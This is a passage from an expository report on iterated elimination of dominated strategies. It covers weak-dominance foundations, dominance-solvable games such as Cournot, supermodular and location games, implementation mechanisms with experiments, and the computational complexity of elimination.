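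In Samuelson's game, Row's first distribution can give L probability 1 and the second can give R probability 1. T and B tie under the first, and T does better under the second. Row regards R as infinitely less likely than L but hasn't ruled it out, so Row still has a reason to avoid B. If Column's list puts T first and B second, Column chooses L. This resolves the circularity, because Row prefers T to B however confident Row is that Column will choose L.

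Row now gives R positive probability at some level, so Row doesn't believe in the usual sense that Column is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues replace belief with "assumption". A player assumes an event if they consider every part of it infinitely more likely than anything outside it. Rationality now means choosing the best action under a list that rules nothing out. These definitions give the same kind of hierarchy as for strict dominance, in which Row is rational, assumes that Column is rational, assumes that Column both is rational and assumes that Row is rational, and so on.

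The main positive result is that rationality with $m$ orders of assumption leaves exactly the actions that survive $m+1$ rounds of full weak elimination. The result requires what Brandenburger and colleagues call a complete model, one that includes every belief of the relevant kind that the players might hold about each other's actions and beliefs.

In the game with the outside option, D is never rational for Row, while M is rational if Row expects L. In a complete model, Column must allow for a Row who expects L and therefore consider M infinitely more likely than D. Column gets the same payoff from L and R when Row plays U, so Column's choice depends only on the comparison between M and D, and Column chooses L. But suppose the players share a background in which nobody thinks Row could expect L. Then U is Row's only rational choice, and Column may consider D more likely than M, since both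 are irrational. If so, Column chooses R, Row expects this and chooses U, and both can assume each other's rationality at every order. R is therefore a reasonable choice in this setting, even though weak elimination removes it.

Under strict dominance, restricting the beliefs that players consider possible can remove actions from the set consistent with common belief in rationality, but it never adds an action outside $S$. Under weak dominance, a restriction can produce a set that shares no profile with the iteratively admissible ones. Someone who predicts (M, L) must therefore defend a claim about which beliefs the players consider possible, as well as the claim that they are rational.

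### Running out of levels

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that rationality and assumption cannot hold at every order at once in a model that is both complete and continuous. Continuity roughly means that small differences between players' types correspond to small differences in their beliefs. In such a model, the iteratively admissible actions therefore cannot be characterized as the actions consistent with those conditions. The only exceptions are games in which a player has no real choice to make.

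This happens because the list of distributions is finite. To assume that Column is rational, Row must rank all the irrational possibilities below the rational ones. To assume that Column also assumes Row's rationality, Row must divide the rational possibilities again. In a complete model, for every order of assumption, some version of Column satisfies it but fails the next, so the divisions never stop and Row eventually runs out of more likely levels. In a smaller model the divisions can stop, as they do when Column never allows for a Row who expects L.

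Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, take the impossibility result to suggest that iterated weak dominance requires players to know something about each other beforehand, and so does not have the same standing as iterated strict dominance. The result matters less for any particular finite game, because elimination stops after finitely many rounds and the positive theorem covers that many orders of assumption. Iterated weak dominance lacks a single condition that works for all finite games, as common belief in rationality does for iterated strict dominance.

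Later work has found such conditions by changing either the model or the notion of assumption. Keisler and Lee (2011), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, drop continuity and construct complete models in which players can assume rationality at every order, which yields the iteratively admissible actions. Catonini and De Vito keep a continuous model that contains all hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs, and weaken assumption to what they call cautious belief. A player now only has to consider each payoff-relevant part of an event infinitely more likely than the event's failure. These parts concern the opponents' actions, and a finite game has finitely many actions, so finer distinctions between the opponents' beliefs no longer use up levels.

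Catonini and De Vito's result also holds when everyone is certain that everyone is cautious. In some games, the original version by Brandenburger and colleagues can justify an iteratively admissible action only if the player allows for an opponent who is not cautious. Brandenburger and colleagues defend this odd feature by arguing that a player who considers everything possible should also consider an incautious opponent possible.

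In *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, Halpern and Pass (2019) give each player a sequence of fallback beliefs. The player first believes that the others reason to some level. If that turns out to be false, the player believes that they reason to the level below, and so on. At each level, the player considers possible every action consistent with that level of reasoning, so no action is ruled out entirely. This works in finite models, and an approximate version uses ordinary probabilities instead of lexicographic beliefs.

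Other authors conclude that the procedure should change. Samet, in *Weakly Dominated Strategies*, proves that common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies leads to a different procedure from iterated weak elimination. The strict counterpart of his procedure is the same as iterated strict dominance. Cubitt and Sugden propose another procedure, which removes more than strict elimination does and avoids the conceptual problems of weak elimination. The disagreement is partly about what "players avoid weakly dominated actions" should mean once players reason about each other, and the formal results don't settle that.

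### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if a player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the opponent. Marx and Swinkels's condition therefore always holds, and every order of weak elimination in a finite game gives an equivalent result. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most that player can be sure of getting with a single action. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (Apt and Simon, 2023) shows that if a finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in actions, a round that removes all weakly dominated actions changes neither player's guaranteed payoff.

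Ewerhart proved in 2002 that if the players also move in turn and see all earlier moves, a finite game with $n$ possible outcomes needs at most $n-1$ rounds of full weak elimination to leave only one outcome. This limit doesn't depend on the number of plans. Chess has three outcomes, so if its rules force every game to end, two rounds are enough, although carrying them out is infeasible in practice.

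To see why, suppose first that White can force a win. A plan that always wins weakly dominates every plan that sometimes doesn't, so one round leaves White with only winning plans. The same holds if Black can force a win. Otherwise both players can force a draw. Consider a plan for Black that loses to some plan for White. In that game, Black at some point moves from a position where Black could still force a draw to one where White can force a win. The first round removes every White plan that reaches this position against Black's plan and then loses, because White could switch to winning play from there. Against White's remaining plans, Black's mistake never leads to a win and sometimes leads to a loss. A plan that secures the draw instead is never worse and sometimes better, so the second round removes the plan with the mistake. The same argument applies to White's mistakes, so only draws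 are left after two rounds.

The general proof repeats this reasoning for games with more outcomes. If either player can guarantee the best outcome still available to them, one more round solves the game. If neither can, two rounds remove at least two outcomes, including each player's best remaining one.

Both restrictions on the game matter. Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game with two outcomes, but the players don't see each other's moves, and neither has a weakly dominated action. If a single player chooses between endings that pay (0, 0) and (0, 1), no moves are hidden, but the player who moves is indifferent between the endings and the other player is not, so again no action can be removed.

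The problem of missing dominators returns in infinite games. Apt and Simon describe a zero-sum game with two outcomes in which Row has an endless list of actions, each weakly dominated by the next. One round of full elimination removes all of Row's actions, even though the game has an equilibrium. They extend the bound of $n-1$ rounds to games where players may have infinitely many moves, provided that every play ends after finitely many moves and all but finitely many endings have the same outcome. It is still unknown whether the bound holds whenever the number of outcomes is finite. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, instead apply weak elimination only to finite approximations of an infinite game. They prove that if mixed strategies may use a broader notion of probability than the standard one, every game with bounded payoffs has some equilibria that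 are limits of equilibria that survive elimination in the approximations.

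## When a game is dominance solvable

Elimination solves a game completely when it leaves each player a single action. Such a game is called dominance solvable, but authors use the term in three senses because they differ on when an action can be removed and what may remain at the end.

### Three meanings of the term

In this report, "dominance solvable" without a qualifier means that the serially undominated set $S$ contains exactly one profile, with mixtures allowed as dominators. Alon and colleagues use a narrower sense in which only actions can dominate. The T, M and B game with Column's variable payoff at 2 is solvable in our sense but not in theirs. A mixture dominates R, and further elimination then leaves one profile, but if only actions can dominate, all nine profiles survive.

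Moulin's version of dominance solvability uses weak dominance and allows several profiles to remain, as long as each player's payoff is the same in all of them. Kingmaker, one of Moulin's voting examples, shows why it is sensible to stop elimination there. Voter 1 names voter 2 or voter 3 as king, and the king picks the outcome. Suppose no voter is indifferent between two outcomes. For voters 2 and 3, planning to pick their favourite weakly dominates every other plan, because it does better if voter 1 names them and ties otherwise. After one round of weak elimination, voter 1 therefore knows what each king would pick. If the two favourites differ, voter 1 names the king whose favourite voter 1 prefers. If they are the same, both of voter 1's actions survive, but the choice between them no longer affects anybody. Strict elimination removes nothing in this game, because a voter who isn't king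 gets the same outcome from every plan.

A finite game that is solvable by actions only is also solvable in the other two senses, because allowing dominance by mixtures or weak dominance can only remove more actions.

### Solvability and unique equilibrium

If strict elimination leaves a single profile $s$ in a finite game, $s$ is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, because strict elimination neither removes nor adds equilibria. Each player would also get a strictly lower payoff by being the only one to deviate from $s$. When a round removed an action $d_i$, some strategy did better than $d_i$ against every remaining combination of the others' actions, including $s_{-i}$. So $d_i$ is not a best response to $s_{-i}$, which leaves $s_i$ as the only one. A game is therefore not dominance solvable if it has an equilibrium from which some player could deviate without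 lowering their payoff.

Moulin's version guarantees neither property. In the game where both players get 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise, eliminating weakly dominated actions leaves only (a, a), but (b, b) is also an equilibrium.

The converse fails even for strict elimination, as Matching Pennies shows. Suppose a mediator recommends sides of the coin according to a distribution $\pi$, with Row's side written first. Row, who wants to match, follows a recommendation of heads only if $\pi(H,H) \ge \pi(H,T)$. The other three recommendations give similar conditions, and together they form a circle:

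$$\pi(H,H) \ge \pi(H,T) \ge \pi(T,T) \ge \pi(T,H) \ge \pi(H,H).$$

In matching pennies, a correlated equilibrium must give all four outcomes equal probability, so the only equilibrium, correlated or Nash, has each player independently choose heads or tails with probability 1/2. But each action is a best response to one of the opponent's actions, so iterated strict dominance eliminates nothing and the game is not dominance solvable.

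A game with a unique equilibrium may not be dominance solvable, even if that equilibrium involves no mixing. Bernheim's game has a single equilibrium, in pure actions, and each player would lose by deviating from it alone, yet nine action profiles survive iterated strict dominance. Uniqueness limits what players can do if their beliefs are correct, but solvability does so even if their beliefs are wrong, as long as those beliefs respect everyone's rationality.

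### Two vendors on a street

The lecture notes *Strict Dominance* include a game that elimination solves by removing the outermost points first and working inward. A street has $n = 2k+1$ points with one customer at each. Two vendors choose points at the same time, every customer goes to the nearer vendor, and the vendors split any customer who is equally far from both. If they choose the same point, each gets $n/2$. With 11 points, a vendor at point 3 gets 5 customers and a vendor at point 8 gets 6.

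Suppose that elimination has already removed the points below $j$ and the matching points at the other end, where $j$ is at most $k$. A vendor at $j$ would do better at $j+1$ wherever the rival is:

- If the rival is at $j$, staying there earns $n/2$, while $j+1$ earns $n-j$, which is more because $j$ is less than half of $n$.
- If the rival is at $j+1$, staying at $j$ earns $j$, and joining the rival earns $n/2$.
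- If the rival is further along, moving one step gains half a customer.

So $j+1$ strictly dominates $j$, and the same argument removes the matching point at the other end. The order of removal is fixed, because $j$ is the best response to a rival at $j-1$ and can't be removed while $j-1$ remains. Each round removes one point from each end, and after $k$ rounds only the middle point, $k+1$, is left. (The notes call the middle point $k$, which doesn't fit their numbering from 1.) With 11 points, this takes five rounds and both vendors end up at 6.

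The solution isn't good for the customers, who walk 30 steps in total to reach the middle. With vendors at 3 and 9 they would walk 15, and each vendor would still get 5.5 customers. But either vendor could then gain by moving inwards.

With an even number of points, $n = 2k$, elimination removes the outer points until only $k$ and $k+1$ remain. Every combination of these two gives each vendor exactly $k$ customers, so neither point dominates the other, even weakly. The game is therefore solvable in Moulin's sense but not in the strict sense.

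### Firms that choose quantities

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Let the price be 1 minus total output, with no costs. A firm that produces $q$ while its rivals together produce $Q$ earns

$$q\,(1 - q - Q).$$

For a given $Q$, this profit is highest at $q = (1-Q)/2$ and falls as $q$ moves away from that point. If the firm knows only that $Q$ lies between $L$ and $H$, with $H$ at most 1, every output above $(1-L)/2$ is too high for every possible $Q$, so $(1-L)/2$ strictly dominates it. Likewise, $(1-H)/2$ strictly dominates every smaller output. Each output in between is a best response to some possible $Q$, so it survives the round.

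With two firms, $Q$ is the other firm's output. Each round halves the range of remaining quantities, which is why they closed in on ⅓ in the earlier example with the bets. After ten rounds the range is less than 0.001 wide.

With a third firm, this process stops after the first round. That round leaves outputs from 0 to ½ for each firm, so two rivals together may produce anything from 0 to 1. The best responses to those totals run from $(1-1)/2 = 0$ to $(1-0)/2 = \tfrac12$, which is the same range. Every output from 0 to ½ therefore survives, although the game has only one equilibrium, in which each firm produces ¼. As long as no firm reaches zero output, each round multiplies the width of the range by half the number of rivals, which is ½ for one rival and 1 for two.

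The top of the range, ½, is the monopoly output. A firm can justify producing it by expecting both rivals to produce nothing, and each rival could justify producing nothing by expecting the other two firms to produce ½ each. Bernheim, who found the same result for any number of firms above two, described such conjectures as extreme and perhaps improbable. But they are consistent with common belief in rationality, so predicting that each firm will produce ¼ requires some other justification.

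Real firms produce whole units, and restricting outputs to a finite grid creates ties. If two firms must choose multiples of 0.01, elimination stops after eight rounds, leaving 0.33 and 0.34. Both outputs earn 0.1122 against 0.33, but against 0.34, an output of 0.33 earns 0.1089 and an output of 0.34 earns 0.1088. So 0.33 dominates 0.34 only weakly, and the game is solvable in Moulin's sense but not by strict dominance. Steps of $1/m$ leave two neighbouring outputs near ⅓, or three if $m$ is a multiple of 3. With three firms the grid hardly matters, and all 51 multiples of 0.01 from 0 to 0.5 survive.

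### Supermodular games

Milgrom and Roberts found a large class of games in which a unique equilibrium in actions does imply solvability. In its simplest form, each player's actions are numbers, and a player's gain from switching to a higher action never falls when the others raise theirs. For actions $b > a$ this means that

$$u_i(b, y) - u_i(a, y)$$

does not decrease as the other players' actions, $y$, increase. Games with this property are supermodular. Examples include adopting a communication system that becomes more useful as more people join, and withdrawing money from a bank while other depositors are doing so.

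By their Theorem 5, each player in a supermodular game has a smallest and a largest serially undominated action, and the profile of smallest actions and the profile of largest actions are both Nash equilibria.

For finite games, the proof lowers a ceiling on each player's actions. Let $h$ be the profile of the players' highest remaining actions, and let $\beta_i$ be player $i$'s largest best response to $h_{-i}$. Take any action $z$ above $\beta_i$ and any remaining profile $y$ of the others. Then

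$$u_i(z, y) - u_i(\beta_i, y) \;\le\; u_i(z, h_{-i}) - u_i(\beta_i, h_{-i}) \;<\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because $y$ is no higher than $h_{-i}$, and the second because $\beta_i$ is the largest best response to $h_{-i}$. So $\beta_i$ strictly dominates every action above it and becomes player $i$'s new ceiling. When the others' ceilings fall, a player's largest best response can't rise, so the ceilings keep falling until they reach a profile $h^*$ at which each player's ceiling is a best response to the others' ceilings, which makes $h^*$ an equilibrium. Elimination never removes an equilibrium, so $h^*$ survives, and no higher action does. The same argument from below raises the players' floors until they reach the smallest equilibrium.

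If the game has only one equilibrium in actions, the floor and the ceiling meet there and a single profile survives. This also rules out any other mixed or correlated equilibrium. In a symmetric game, all players have the same floor and the same ceiling, so a single symmetric equilibrium in actions is enough. Milgrom and Roberts also allow infinitely many players, as well as actions with several components, such as a country's stock of arms in each period of an arms race. They need continuity conditions for infinite action sets, and they assume that raising one component of a player's own action never makes raising another less attractive.

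Price competition shows the contrast with Cournot. Suppose firm $i$ sells $1 - p_i + \tfrac12 \bar p$ units at no cost, where $\bar p$ is the average of its rivals' prices. Its best price is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \bar p$, which rises with the others' prices. Starting from prices between 0 and 1, one round leaves 0.5 to 0.75, the next leaves 0.625 to 0.6875, and further rounds shrink the range toward ⅔. The number of firms makes no difference because the average of the rivals' prices stays in the same range. Milgrom and Roberts show that pricing games with several standard forms of demand have a unique equilibrium in actions, so they are all solvable. For some of these games the condition holds only after taking logarithms of profits, which is harmless because the proof compares payoffs only at action profiles.

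The theorem also applies to a Cournot duopoly if we reverse the order of one firm's actions. A firm gains less from expanding when its rival expands, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. But if "higher" means more output for one firm and less output for the other, both firms satisfy it. With three firms this is impossible, because each pair would need opposite orders and there are only two directions. This is why the same demand curve gives a solvable game with two firms but not with three.

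Because the analyst chooses how to order the actions, the class has no sharp natural boundary. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out that someone who already knows a game's equilibria can usually order the actions so that best responses rise with the others' actions, although this has little practical use. They also cite evidence from Belgian manufacturing that large firms respond strongly to their competitors' prices and small firms don't respond at all, so whether a market fits the theory may depend on which firms are in it.

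The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the location game with 11 points, a player who moves from point 1 to point 2 gains 4.5 customers if the rival is at 2, and 0.5 if the rival is at 3 or beyond. Because the gain falls when the rival moves from 2 to 3, the game is not supermodular in its natural order, but elimination still solves it.

When a supermodular game has several equilibria, the bounds can be too wide to help. In a bank run, everyone withdrawing and nobody withdrawing may both be equilibria, and then elimination removes nothing between them. Even then, if a change makes higher actions more attractive to every player, neither the smallest nor the largest surviving action can fall. Many learning processes also end up between these bounds.

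### How often random games are solvable

Alon and colleagues measured how common dominance-solvable games are by drawing two-player games at random. For each action of the opponent, a player's ranking of their own actions is drawn uniformly and independently, with no ties. They count an action as dominated only if another action, not just a mixture of actions, dominates it.

The 2×2 case takes three lines. Row prefers one action against Column's first action and one against the second, and these agree with probability ½, in which case Row has a dominated action. The same is true of Column. If either player has a dominated action, removing it leaves the other player with a simple choice, so the game is solvable unless neither has one:

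$$1 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

The remaining quarter divides equally between games like Matching Pennies, which have no equilibrium in actions, and games like the Battle of the Sexes, which have two.

Now let Column have $n$ actions while Row still has two. Order Column's actions from best to worst against Row's first action. The $j$th action in this order is undominated exactly when it is better than all $j-1$ actions before it against Row's second action, which happens with probability $1/j$. The top action is always undominated, and Row prefers one of the two rows against it. The game is solvable if Row prefers the same row against all of Column's other undominated actions. The $j$th action spoils this if it is undominated and Row prefers the other row against it, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2j}$. These events are independent for different $j$, so the probability of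 solvability is

$$\prod_{j=2}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2j}\right).$$

This gives ¾ for two actions, ⅝ for three and about 0.35 for ten. For large $n$ it is close to $2/\sqrt{\pi n}$, which is about 11 percent for a hundred actions. Alon and colleagues derive the same formula differently, using the Stirling numbers, which count permutations with a given number of cycles.

The probability falls much faster if both players have many actions. When Row has $m$ actions and Column has $n$, with $m \le n$, the probability is at least $n^{-(m-1)}$, the chance that Column has a strictly dominant action. It is at most $C_1 n^{-C_2 m}$ for positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, so the exponent grows in proportion to $m$. In simulations, fewer than 5 percent of 7×7 games are solvable. The probability of a unique equilibrium in actions, however, approaches $1/e$, or about 37 percent, as both players' action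 sets grow, so solvable games become a vanishing share of the games with such an equilibrium.

Larger solvable games also take more rounds to solve. A 2×$n$ game never takes more than three, but most large solvable ones take all three. Solvable 10×10 games take more than seven rounds on average, well beyond the two or three that people usually manage in experiments.

Even when it doesn't solve a game, elimination can make it much smaller, provided one player has far fewer actions than the other. If Row has two actions and Column has a hundred, Column keeps about five on average. If both players have similar numbers of actions, as in an 8×8 game, elimination usually removes hardly any.

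Economists don't study random games, so Alon and colleagues repeated their simulations for symmetric games, games of pure common interest, constant-sum games and games in which best responses rise with the opponent's action. Only the last kind was solvable more often than unrestricted random games, and fewer than 2 percent of its 8×8 games were solvable. Solvable games were less common among 86 symmetric 3×3 games from laboratory experiments than among random games of the same size. Allowing mixed dominators made little difference when payoffs came from uniform or normal distributions, although the proved bounds allow a larger difference. These results make supermodular games with a unique equilibrium look exceptional, because they are solvable due to a structure that a random payoff table is very unlikely to have.

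### Designing games to be solvable

A person who designs a vote or an auction can try to write rules that make the game solvable. The designer wants the participants' choices to lead to a particular outcome, which depends on preferences the designer doesn't know. If the game has several equilibria, the participants may reach the wrong one or fail to coordinate. In theory, a solvable game avoids both problems.

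With three or more possible outcomes and no limits on preferences, dictatorship is the only rule without chance under which honesty is always best. Moulin therefore asked for solvability by weak dominance instead, which voting by veto satisfies. Suppose two voters choose among a, b and c. Voter 1 vetoes one option, then voter 2 vetoes one of the other two, and the last option wins. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them b, a, c. Voter 2's weakly dominant plan is to veto the worse of whatever two options remain. If voter 1 vetoes c, voter 2 vetoes a and b wins. If voter 1 vetoes b, voter 2 vetoes c and a wins. The rule isn't strategy-proof, since voter 1 gains by not vetoing the worst option, but two rounds of weak elimination solve the game. Moulin also proved that another procedure, voting by elimination, is solvable, treats all voters alike and never selects an option when everyone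 prefers another.

*Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) gives the central result for strict dominance. Although solvable games are rare, a designer can build one for almost any purpose. The result assumes that participants know each other's preferences but the designer does not. With three or more participants and very weak conditions on preferences, the designer can take any rule that assigns outcomes to preferences and build a finite game whose only surviving profile produces the rule's outcome with probability as close to 1 as desired. Because only one profile survives, there are no unwanted mixed equilibria. Earlier constructions often ignored mixed strategies or used "integer games", in which, for example, whoever names the largest number gets their way. Integer games avoid bad equilibria only because nobody has a best response.

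The method divides the decision into many small pieces and fines whoever departs first from the designer's plan. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, describe a two-player version based on this game:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 200, 200 |

The designer wants (a, a), even though both players prefer (b, b). Each player submits a list of ten choices. Choices at the same position in the two lists are matched, and each match pays a tenth of the amount in the table. A player pays a fine of 50 if their first b comes before the opponent's or at the same position.

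If a list starts with b, changing only that first choice to a gives a list that strictly dominates it. When the opponent's list also starts with b, the player loses 20 from the first match but avoids the fine, for a gain of 30. When the opponent's list starts with a, the player gains 10 from the match, and the fine is at worst the same as before. The first round therefore removes every list that starts with b. The same argument then applies to the second choice, and so on, until only the list of ten a's remains after ten rounds. Nobody pays a fine at this solution. With more pieces, each match is worth less, so a smaller fine is enough. With 1,000 pieces, any fine above 0.2 would work.

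Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, used this game to criticize the theory. A tiny fine works only through a very long chain of eliminations, and they thought that players with an alternative as obvious as (b, b) "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance". Abreu and Matsushima (1992) replied in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, defending that logic as an extension of ordinary decision theory. Common knowledge of rationality can lead to paradoxes when players move in turn, because a player may see a move that no rational opponent would have made. In this mechanism everyone chooses at once, so no player can use such a move to justify an iteratively dominated list. This argument is sound, but it addresses whether players have a good reason to abandon the procedure, while Glazer and Rosenthal were predicting what players would do.

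The two sides agreed that an experiment could test that prediction, and *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (Sefton and Yavaş, 1996) reports one. It used a similar game, in which the better outcome paid 480 and the designer's outcome 240, with a fine of 90 and lists of 4, 8 or 12 choices. The theory predicts full compliance with 8 or 12 choices but makes no clear prediction for 4, where the fine is too small to start the eliminations. In the later rounds with 8 or 12 choices, only about one list in thirty followed the designer's plan throughout, while 29 of the 30 lists did in the last round with 4 choices. In all three versions, people tended to make three or four of the designer's choices and then switch to the better-paying option, and with only four choices this was enough to complete the list.

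So dividing the decision into more pieces, which strengthens the mechanism in theory, weakened it in the first experiment. More pieces did help in a second experiment, where the designer's outcome was better for both players but also riskier. The theory still predicted behaviour poorly, but the eliminations no longer led away from an outcome both players preferred.

With experience, players reach the predicted outcome more often, but still not reliably. Katok and colleagues found that in the ten-choice game, 95 percent of the lists started with *a*, so hardly anyone chose a strictly dominated list. The share of games reaching the predicted outcome rose from none of the 43 in the first paid round to 30 percent in the last, and was 15 percent overall.

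One possible remedy is to make the chain of reasoning easier to see. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, prove that solving a game by elimination is equivalent to working backwards through some game played in turns. The sequence of moves shows players where to start, which the payoff table does not. Glazer and Perry (1994), in *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction*, designed a sequential version of the mechanism, in which players reveal their choices one at a time and the last to choose b pays the fine. Katok and colleagues tested this version too, and only 10 percent of games reached the predicted outcome, fewer than when players submitted whole lists at once.

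## Computing the surviving set

A computer can find the surviving set by repeatedly testing for dominated actions and removing them. For strict dominance, this is fast even in large games. A single run of weak elimination is also fast, but finding which results are possible under different orders of removal may take far longer.

### Dominance by actions

The pseudocode below finds the set that survives elimination by actions only. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) defines this set round by round, but the order of strict elimination doesn't matter, so the code can delete each dominated action as soon as it finds it.

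```
for each player i:
    X_i := A_i
repeat:
    changed := false
    for each player i and each action a in X_i:
        for each other action b in X_i:
            if u_i(b, y) > u_i(a, y) for every profile y
                    of the others' remaining actions:
                delete a from X_i
                changed := true
                go on to the next a
until changed = false
return the sets X_i
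```

If the code tests Row's actions before Column's, it solves the T, M and B game with $x = 0$ in three passes instead of four rounds, because it has already deleted B when it tests L in the second pass. A fourth pass deletes nothing.

To bound the work, let $P$ be the number of action profiles and let $K = \sum_i (|A_i| - 1)$, the largest possible number of deletions. Each of player $i$'s actions has $|A_i| - 1$ possible dominators, and checking one of them takes a comparison for every profile of the others. A pass therefore makes at most $PK$ comparisons. At most $K$ passes delete something and one more finds nothing, so the total is at most

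$$P\,K\,(K+1).$$

A 3×3 game needs at most $9 \cdot 4 \cdot 5 = 180$ comparisons. If each of two players has a thousand actions, the bound is about four trillion. Most runs need far fewer comparisons, because the code can reject a possible dominator at the first profile where it does no better.

### Counting obstructions

Much of this work is repetition, because the code compares every pair of rows from the beginning each time a single column is removed. *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games* (Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1988) avoids this in two-player games by keeping a count for every ordered pair of a player's actions. For strict dominance, the count for "$b$ over $a$" is the number of the opponent's remaining actions against which $b$ earns no more than $a$. When the count reaches zero, $b$ dominates $a$.

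In the T, M and B game with $x = 0$, four of these counts account for the whole elimination:

| Pair | At the start | After R goes | After B goes | After L goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over R | 0 | | | |
| T over B | 1 | 0 | | |
| C over L | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| T over M | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the initial counts take about $mn(m+n)$ comparisons. After deleting a row, the method checks each pair of columns once and subtracts 1 from that pair's count if the row was an obstruction. This takes about $n^2$ steps, and the same update after deleting a column takes about $m^2$. Since there are fewer than $m+n$ deletions, the total grows like $(m+n)^3$ instead of $(m+n)^4$. For two players with a thousand actions each, the method takes several billion steps instead of four trillion.

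Knuth and colleagues studied a looser test, under which $b$ can eliminate $a$ if $b$ never does worse than $a$, even if the two always tie. They stated that the final game is unique except for the order of its rows and columns. *The Computational Complexity of Iterated Elimination of Dominated Strategies* (Pauly, 2016) gives a counterexample. Row has one action, which earns 0 against Column's first action and 1 against the second, and Column earns 0 from either. Column can delete either action, so Row may end with 0 or 1. The mistake doesn't affect the strict version of the method, which differs only in counting ties as obstructions.

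### Why more processors may not help much

The comparisons within a round don't depend on each other, so many processors could make them at the same time. But a round can't begin until the previous one has finished, and some games need as many rounds as there are actions to delete.

Knuth and colleagues proved that their version of elimination is P-hard, even in zero-sum games. A simple translation therefore turns any problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) into a question about whether elimination removes a particular action. A P-hard problem that is itself solvable in polynomial time is called P-complete. If a parallel method could solve a P-complete problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a polynomial number of processors, then every problem solvable in polynomial time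 could be solved within such limits. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. Knuth and colleagues also claimed P-completeness, but their argument relied on the false uniqueness claim. Pauly later proved P-completeness for zero-sum games.

Pauly also proved that strict elimination by actions is P-complete, even with only three different payoffs. The proof turns a logic circuit into a game in which deleting an action means that its gate is true. AND gates become rows and OR gates become columns. An AND gate's row earns 1 against the columns of the OR gates that feed into it and 0 against the rest. Another row, which always earns 1 and is never deleted, dominates the AND gate's row once all those columns have been deleted, meaning that all the gate's inputs are true. The column player's payoffs ensure that an OR gate's column can be deleted once at least one of its two inputs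 has been. Elimination then works through the circuit layer by layer, so a general way to skip rounds would also skip layers of any circuit.

With only two payoffs, 0 and 1, the problem becomes easy to solve in parallel. One action then strictly dominates another only if the first always earns 1 and the second always earns 0. The game can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each action to every opposing action against which it earns 1. If each player has an action that always earns 1, elimination repeatedly deletes the actions with no outgoing arrows, so an action survives exactly when some path from it leads into a cycle. Fast parallel methods can find such paths.

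P-completeness is a worst-case result, and many games have shortcuts. Elimination takes $k$ rounds in the two-vendor game on a street with $2k+1$ points, but anyone who knows the pattern can identify the middle point as the survivor without running those rounds.

### A linear program for mixtures

Comparing actions in pairs can't find every mixture that dominates an action, because there are infinitely many mixtures to try. Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can search all of them at once. To test action $a$ of player $i$, choose a weight $p_b$ for each of the player's other remaining actions and a margin $\varepsilon$, and solve

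$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \ & \varepsilon \\
\text{subject to } \ & \sum_b p_b\, u_i(b, y) \ge u_i(a, y) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } y \in X_{-i}, \\
& \sum_b p_b = 1, \qquad p_b \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

For given weights, the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is the mixture's smallest advantage over $a$. So $a$ is strictly dominated exactly when the optimum is positive.

In the T, M and B game with $x = 2$, a mixture with weight $q$ on L and $1-q$ on C has these advantages over R:

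- $1 - q$ against T,
- $2 - q$ against M,
- $2q - 1$ against B.

The second is always larger than the first, so only T and B matter. Raising $q$ lowers the advantage against T and increases the advantage against B, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which requires $1 - q = 2q - 1$, or $q = \tfrac23$. The optimal mixture gives L weight $\tfrac23$ and C weight $\tfrac13$, and beats R by at least $\tfrac13$ against every row.

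For $x$ from 0 to 3, the best weight on L is $x/3$ and the margin is $1 - x/3$. At $x = 2.9999$ the margin is about 0.00003, so a program that rounds its numbers can get a close case wrong. Exact fractions avoid this.

Each linear program also has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds the belief most favourable to the tested action. For $x = 2$, that belief gives T probability $\tfrac23$ and B $\tfrac13$. L and C then each have an expected payoff of $\tfrac53$ and R has $\tfrac43$, so R falls short by $\tfrac13$ even under this belief. If $x = 3$, all three have an expected payoff of $\tfrac53$, and R is a best response. Solving the two programs therefore produces either a mixture that dominates the action or a belief that justifies it, whereas the separating hyperplane proof only shows that one of these exists.

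*Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) uses a different program that gives the same answer. It first adds a constant to make all payoffs positive. It then drops the requirement that the weights add up to 1 and finds the smallest total weight that earns at least as much as $a$ against every combination of opponents' actions. The action $a$ is strictly dominated exactly when this total is below 1. For R the minimum is 0.8, with 0.6 on L and 0.2 on C. Adding the unused 0.2 to C gives the mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 that eliminated R earlier.

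### The cost of a full run

A full run with mixtures tests every remaining action, deletes the dominated ones and starts again. If the players have $N$ actions in total, the first pass solves at most $N$ programs, the next at most $N - 1$, and so on. The total is at most

$$\frac{N(N+1)}{2}.$$

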